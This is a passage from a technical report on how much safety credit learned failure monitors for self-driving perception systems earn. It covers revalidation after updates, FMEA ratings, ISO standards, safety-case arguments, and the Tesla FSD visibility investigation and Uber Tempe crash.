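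Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without estimating how common it is. Their car was immature and crashed every one to four kilometres without the monitor. The monitor could brake only just before a crash, so its false alarms could never cause one. In real traffic, a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. They followed only one training run. Each figure in the table comes from at most 600 drives, so chance may explain part of the 18% increase, though the crash rate with the monitor rose at all four traffic levels.

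### What to do after each software update

An update to the component also makes a learned failure predictor's training data out of date, because the labels and any activations it learned from came from the old version.

Suppose the detector from the 10,000-frame test drive gets an update, and the new version fails on only 240 frames of the same drive:

| Failures on the test drive | Total | Caught | Missed |
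|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Fixed by the update | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Still present | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Introduced by the update | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| New version | 240 | 130 | 110 |

The new detector fails 40% less often, but there are now 110 silent failures instead of 100. The conditional miss rate has risen from 25% to 46%. For the number of silent failures not to rise, the new miss rate must satisfy:

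new miss rate ≤ old miss rate × (old failure rate / new failure rate)

Here the limit is 0.25 × 400/240, or about 42%. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the network and its monitor together after every change to the network. For a perception monitor, this could work as follows:

1. **Relabel.** Run the old and new components on the same drives, which neither has trained on, and label the failures of both by the same criterion. Then list the failures that the update fixed, left in place or introduced.
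2. **Measure the miss rate again.** Run the existing monitor at its existing threshold and measure its conditional miss rate and false alarm rate on the new component. Check failures in the vehicle's path separately, since an update can reduce total errors while adding dangerous ones.
3. **Retrain the monitor or reject the update.** If the miss rate is too high, retrain the monitor on held-out failures of the new component and set its threshold on other drives. Check that it still catches the persistent failures that the old monitor caught. If it still misses too many, keep the old component and monitor.
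4. **Test the pair in the loop.** Run the old and new pairs through the same scenarios with their fallbacks active, and count all crashes, including those that false alarms cause. Add runs with perfect perception to find scenarios that the planner can't handle anyway. Runs with the fallback at random times, which were missing from Daftry and colleagues' drone test, show how much of the benefit comes from the alarms.

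The second step takes longer as the component improves. A detector that fails half as often needs twice as much driving to produce the same number of failures, so developers may want to search for difficult scenes in a simulator. Cheng and colleagues did this by looking for scenarios similar to those their monitor had predicted wrongly. After six hours of simulation and retraining, the monitor flagged 31% of the dangerous highway frames and 48% of the dangerous junction frames that it had previously missed. Six hours of random scenarios gave 14% and 39%. They kept the driving software fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether this method would keep up with a changing component. These scenes are useful for training, but developers still have to measure the miss rate on representative drives.

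Vehicles already on the road can supply new examples too. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), when the monitor detects an anomaly, it saves the sensor data and perception results for later retraining. But saving data only after an alarm leaves out the failures the monitor misses, which are the examples most needed to improve it. Developers should also save a random sample of drives without alarms and check them against another sensor or human labels.

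## How much credit a monitor earns in a safety case

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developers usually have to convince an assessor that it is safe enough. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results and other evidence. They give a monitor credit in that argument when they assume that some of the perception system's failures will do no harm because the monitor catches them. The assessor has to decide how much of that credit the evidence supports.

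### One row of a failure analysis

Engineers often decide how much credit to give a monitor during a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which they list the ways a system can fail and rate each one. In a common version, they rate severity, frequency and detectability from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the three ratings. A failure that nothing would detect gets a 10 for detectability, and the developers cite the monitor to justify a lower rating.

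One row, with illustrative numbers, covers a detector that misses a pedestrian in the car's path at night. Severity is 10, frequency is 4, and detectability without a monitor is 10, so the product is 400. On the company's scale, detectability falls by one point for every full 10% of failures that the monitor catches. Any row with a product above 100 needs a design change.

In testing, the detector missed a pedestrian 1,000 times, 800 by day and 200 at night. The monitor caught 760 of the daytime failures (95%) but only 120 of the nighttime failures (60%), for an overall recall of 88%. Since this row of the safety case is about night driving, the right figure is 60%.

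Even a catch rate of 60% may be too high, because the labels leave out pedestrians who were too dark for the annotators to see. Other common causes, such as a film of road salt on the windscreen, may never have occurred during the test drives. If 20% of real night failures have causes like these and the monitor misses all of them, it catches 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, of the total. The 20% should include only causes that are missing from the test, because the 60% already accounts for the others.

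| Basis for the rating | Failures caught | Silent failures per 1,000 misses at night | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Average recall | 88% | 120 | 2 | 80 |
| Night recall | 60% | 400 | 4 | 160 |
| Night recall with common causes | 48% | 520 | 6 | 240 |

The row passes only if the developers use the average recall, in which case silent failures at night would be more than four times as common as they claimed.

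The 20% allowance is the hardest number to defend because it describes failures that the developers haven't observed. An assessor can instead work backwards from the result needed to pass. If a better monitor caught 90% of the night failures in the test, the row would pass only with an allowance of 11% or less, and the assessor could ask whether an allowance that low is plausible. A 20% allowance also caps the credit at 80%, even for a monitor that caught every failure in the test, so further training would not help unless the monitor also shared less with the detector.

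The other inputs are uncertain too. With only 200 night failures, the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 53% to 67%, even if the failures are unrelated. An alarm must also come early enough to count as coverage. If one alarm in ten comes too late for the car to stop, the 48% falls to 43%.

The product of the ratings is a crude measure because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. With the average recall, the product falls to a fifth of its original value, but silent failures fall to about an eighth. Many companies also use the detectability column to rate how likely their tests are to find a design fault before release, and a monitor in the vehicle does not improve that likelihood. The developers therefore have to state which meaning of detectability they intend, and the assessor should look at the number of silent failures as well as the rating.

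### What the standards require

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can sometimes split a strict requirement between two parts of the system, for example by replacing one level D requirement with two at level B. This split, called ASIL decomposition, makes each part easier to develop.

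According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each of the two decomposed requirements must achieve the safety goal independently, and developers must assign them to sufficiently independent parts. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original level. The rules for decomposition are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), an edition now due for revision. It also includes a clause on dependent failure analysis, the search for causes that would make both parts fail, and an annex with a framework for identifying such causes.

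A failure predictor has trouble meeting the condition for decomposition. It can't locate a pedestrian, so it achieves the safety goal only if the fallback is safe without that information. If it reads the detector's activations, it also stops working when the detector does. A monitor with its own camera and computer comes closer to meeting the condition, but the developers would still have to show that the monitor and detector don't miss the same pedestrians.

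A monitor with a lower integrity level than the detector must also not disrupt it. The safety consultancy exida quotes the 2011 edition's definition of interference, which covers failures that spread from a part with a lower level, or none, to a part with a higher one. A monitor could interfere with the detector this way by using up the memory of a graphics processor they share. Engineers can test for this much more easily than for shared blind spots, because they can overload the monitor and time the detector.

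A larger difficulty is that ISO 26262 covers faults, and a detector can miss a pedestrian without one. ISO states that the standard does not address the nominal performance of systems, and a detector can run exactly as designed and still miss someone in dark clothing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, where they describe the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Developers following the standard are expected to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unsuitable for perception because a detector will always miss some pedestrians, however much its developers improve it. The 2019 paper on decomposition, listed before publication as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*,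 proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such shortcomings in sensors and perception.

Three other standards cover more of the problem:

- ISO 21448 concerns hazards from perception and decision-making that work as designed but not well enough. For Level 3 and above, it suggests turning a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do that.
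- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that the developers already have performance targets for each AI component.
- UL 4600 applies to autonomous products of all kinds, including trains. Gleirscher and colleagues note that it sets no quantitative requirements tied to integrity levels.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest fit, because a learned monitor that a safety case relies on is itself a safety-related AI component. The monitor's developers would still have to work out what miss rate it needs. None of these accounts includes a rule for how much credit a learned monitor earns, so the developers have to justify the credit they claim.

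Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed for a safety case. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After allowing for failures that the sample may not include, the estimated failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

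Suppose, though, that a common cause disables two of the sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000. The system would then miss about ten times as many pedestrians as calculated, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Werling and colleagues call their calculation a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

### A monitor argument, claim by claim

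Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, in work sponsored by the UK defence laboratory Dstl. Each argument consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The templates also include objections, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false.

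Suppose the developers claim that their monitor catches 90% of night failures. A new test in which it catches only half of them would rebut the claim. Discovering that the annotators for the original test couldn't see pedestrians in dark clothing would undercut the claim, because the true figure might still be 90% but the original test would no longer show it.

Their monitor template combines three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and developers must justify the combination. This requirement is useful because three monitors can add little to one another. On the landing approach that Dario and colleagues studied, three monitors together caught no more failures than three unrelated ones would have.

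Applied to the night-time pedestrian monitor, the method could produce an argument with five claims:

1. The labels mark the failures that matter. The obvious objection is that the annotators worked from the same dark images as the detector. The developers could answer it by checking a sample of night frames against a thermal camera.
2. The monitor catches at least 60% of labelled night failures. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient test coverage as a typical source of doubt, and here the 200 failures might come from a few streets on a few nights. Results from streets that the monitor has never seen would help.
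3. At most 20% of night failures have common causes that the test missed. Personal bias is another doubt on their list, and the people who chose this number want the monitor to pass. Someone outside the team could list what the monitor and detector share, from the windscreen to the annotators, and test what can be tested, for example by driving with a dirty windscreen.
4. An alarm leads to a safe stop in time. The planner may overrule the alarm, or the car may stop somewhere dangerous. Only closed-loop tests with the real fallback can answer this.
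5. The other four claims will stay true. A software update can make the monitor out of date, and so can a new city or a replacement camera.

The fifth claim needs the most ongoing work, because monitor coverage can fall even when an update improves the driving software. Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for changes over time, in which developers show that each change is adequate, that they have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that their infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

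Vardal and colleagues propose that whenever developers retrain the component, they also recreate its monitors and update the written justification for the monitoring. In their process, the monitor also detects changes in the vehicle or its surroundings that make the safety case invalid. An alarm can lead developers to reassess and retrain the component. But if the monitor misses a change, the old safety case stays in force, so developers also need to check a random sample of drives without alarms.

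It is also unclear how to combine several doubts into an overall level of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and say that in many situations developers will work qualitatively, addressing each objection until they judge it no longer significant. Two assessors could therefore accept the same evidence but disagree about how much credit the monitor earns.

*The missing link* also points out that the 2021 templates don't show how a detector's performance affects a vehicle's crash rate. One of their sample claims is that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

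The paper's template connects the two by calculation. It starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides that limit among combinations of a driving situation and a sequence of errors. In one example, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle. For each combination, the developers set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often they end in a crash. They then break down the error rate by visibility condition, multiplying the rate in each condition by how common that condition is.

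Developers can include a monitor in this calculation by also multiplying by the fraction of the detector's failures that it misses in each condition. In the earlier example, the monitor's average recall of 88% didn't show how much worse it did at night. It missed 40 failures by day and 80 at night, so two thirds of the silent failures happened at night, although only a fifth of the detector's failures did.

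### Weather in the freight-train argument

Gleirscher and colleagues' assessment of a driverless freight train shows how an argument for independence can leave weather as a common cause of failure. Their limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours corresponds to the second-strictest of four safety integrity levels. They justify this level by noting that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

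A fault tree is a diagram that traces the causes of a dangerous failure, starting from the hazard and branching into the events that could lead to it. For example, a pair of camera channels can miss an obstacle if both fail at once, or if they disagree and the software that compares them mishandles the disagreement.

Gleirscher and colleagues list fog, snow and sandstorms as possible causes of an undetected sensor fault in one channel. To guard against both sensors failing at once, they rely on redundant hardware, which makes breakdowns independent, and on the sensors' ability to detect their own degradation. Redundant hardware doesn't protect against fog, because fog reaches both cameras together, and their statistical test of independence leaves weather out. Their argument about weather therefore depends entirely on the sensors detecting their own degradation.

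The sensors would have to report such problems very reliably to stay within the limit, which allows all six channels together to miss about one obstacle in 800,000. If fog hid 1% of obstacles from every camera, the sensors would have to report the problem in all but about 1 in 8,000 of those cases. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. Radar would help most in fog, which barely affects it.

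### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether a degradation detector in millions of Tesla cars works. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced the detector to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

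NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

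In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed data on two versions of the degradation software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked for the sizes of their training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These questions suggest that both versions are learned classifiers. Tesla must also report the time between an obstruction coming into view and the alert.

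Some of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, news outlets had reported neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

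The crashes show that silent failures happen in a deployed system whose degradation detector relies on the same cameras as its perception, but not why the detector failed. Glare may have hidden the evidence that it was degrading the images, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or its training set may have contained too little glare.

The crashes also don't give a miss rate, because the investigators started from crashes. If the detector caught 99% of dangerous degradation, most of the cases it caught would never reach the files, which would still be full of the 1% it missed. The counts that NHTSA has requested would be more useful, provided that Tesla's test set resembles real driving. But they would measure how well the software recognises poor visibility, not how well it predicts when FSD will miss a vehicle.

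Tesla found in its own analysis that an updated version might have affected three of the nine incidents. The nine are all cases in which the earlier warnings had failed or come too late, and an affected incident would not necessarily have been prevented, so the update's coverage cannot be put at one third. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to report too few crashes.

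The driver is the fallback in these cars. Werling and colleagues explain that developers of Level 0 to 2 systems can accept less strict requirements because a driver can handle most remaining failures. This reasoning holds only if the driver knows when to take over, and NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD.

### The disabled brakes in the Uber crash

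The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, happened with a backup system switched off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. The software did not use the tracking history of objects whose classification had changed, so it never predicted her path correctly.

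Uber's software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it suppressed its response for one second, then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of an emergency stop. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

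The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber's engineers had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

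Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the crash happened at night. The NTSB concluded that turning the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while Uber's own software was driving.

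The Volvo system was a second detector with its own access to the brakes, not a failure predictor, so the crash gives no direct evidence about learned monitors. It does show that separate sensors in the same car can interfere with each other. A safety case should give a monitor no credit in any driving mode where the monitor is off, and it must specify which command the brakes obey when two systems disagree.

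A learned monitor might have flagged the repeated changes of classification as a sign of failure. If it had raised an alarm when the software first detected the pedestrian, the vehicle, travelling at 45 mph, would have been about 113 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than a third of that distance. But the investigators did not test such a monitor, and it would have needed a fallback that didn't depend on the operator.
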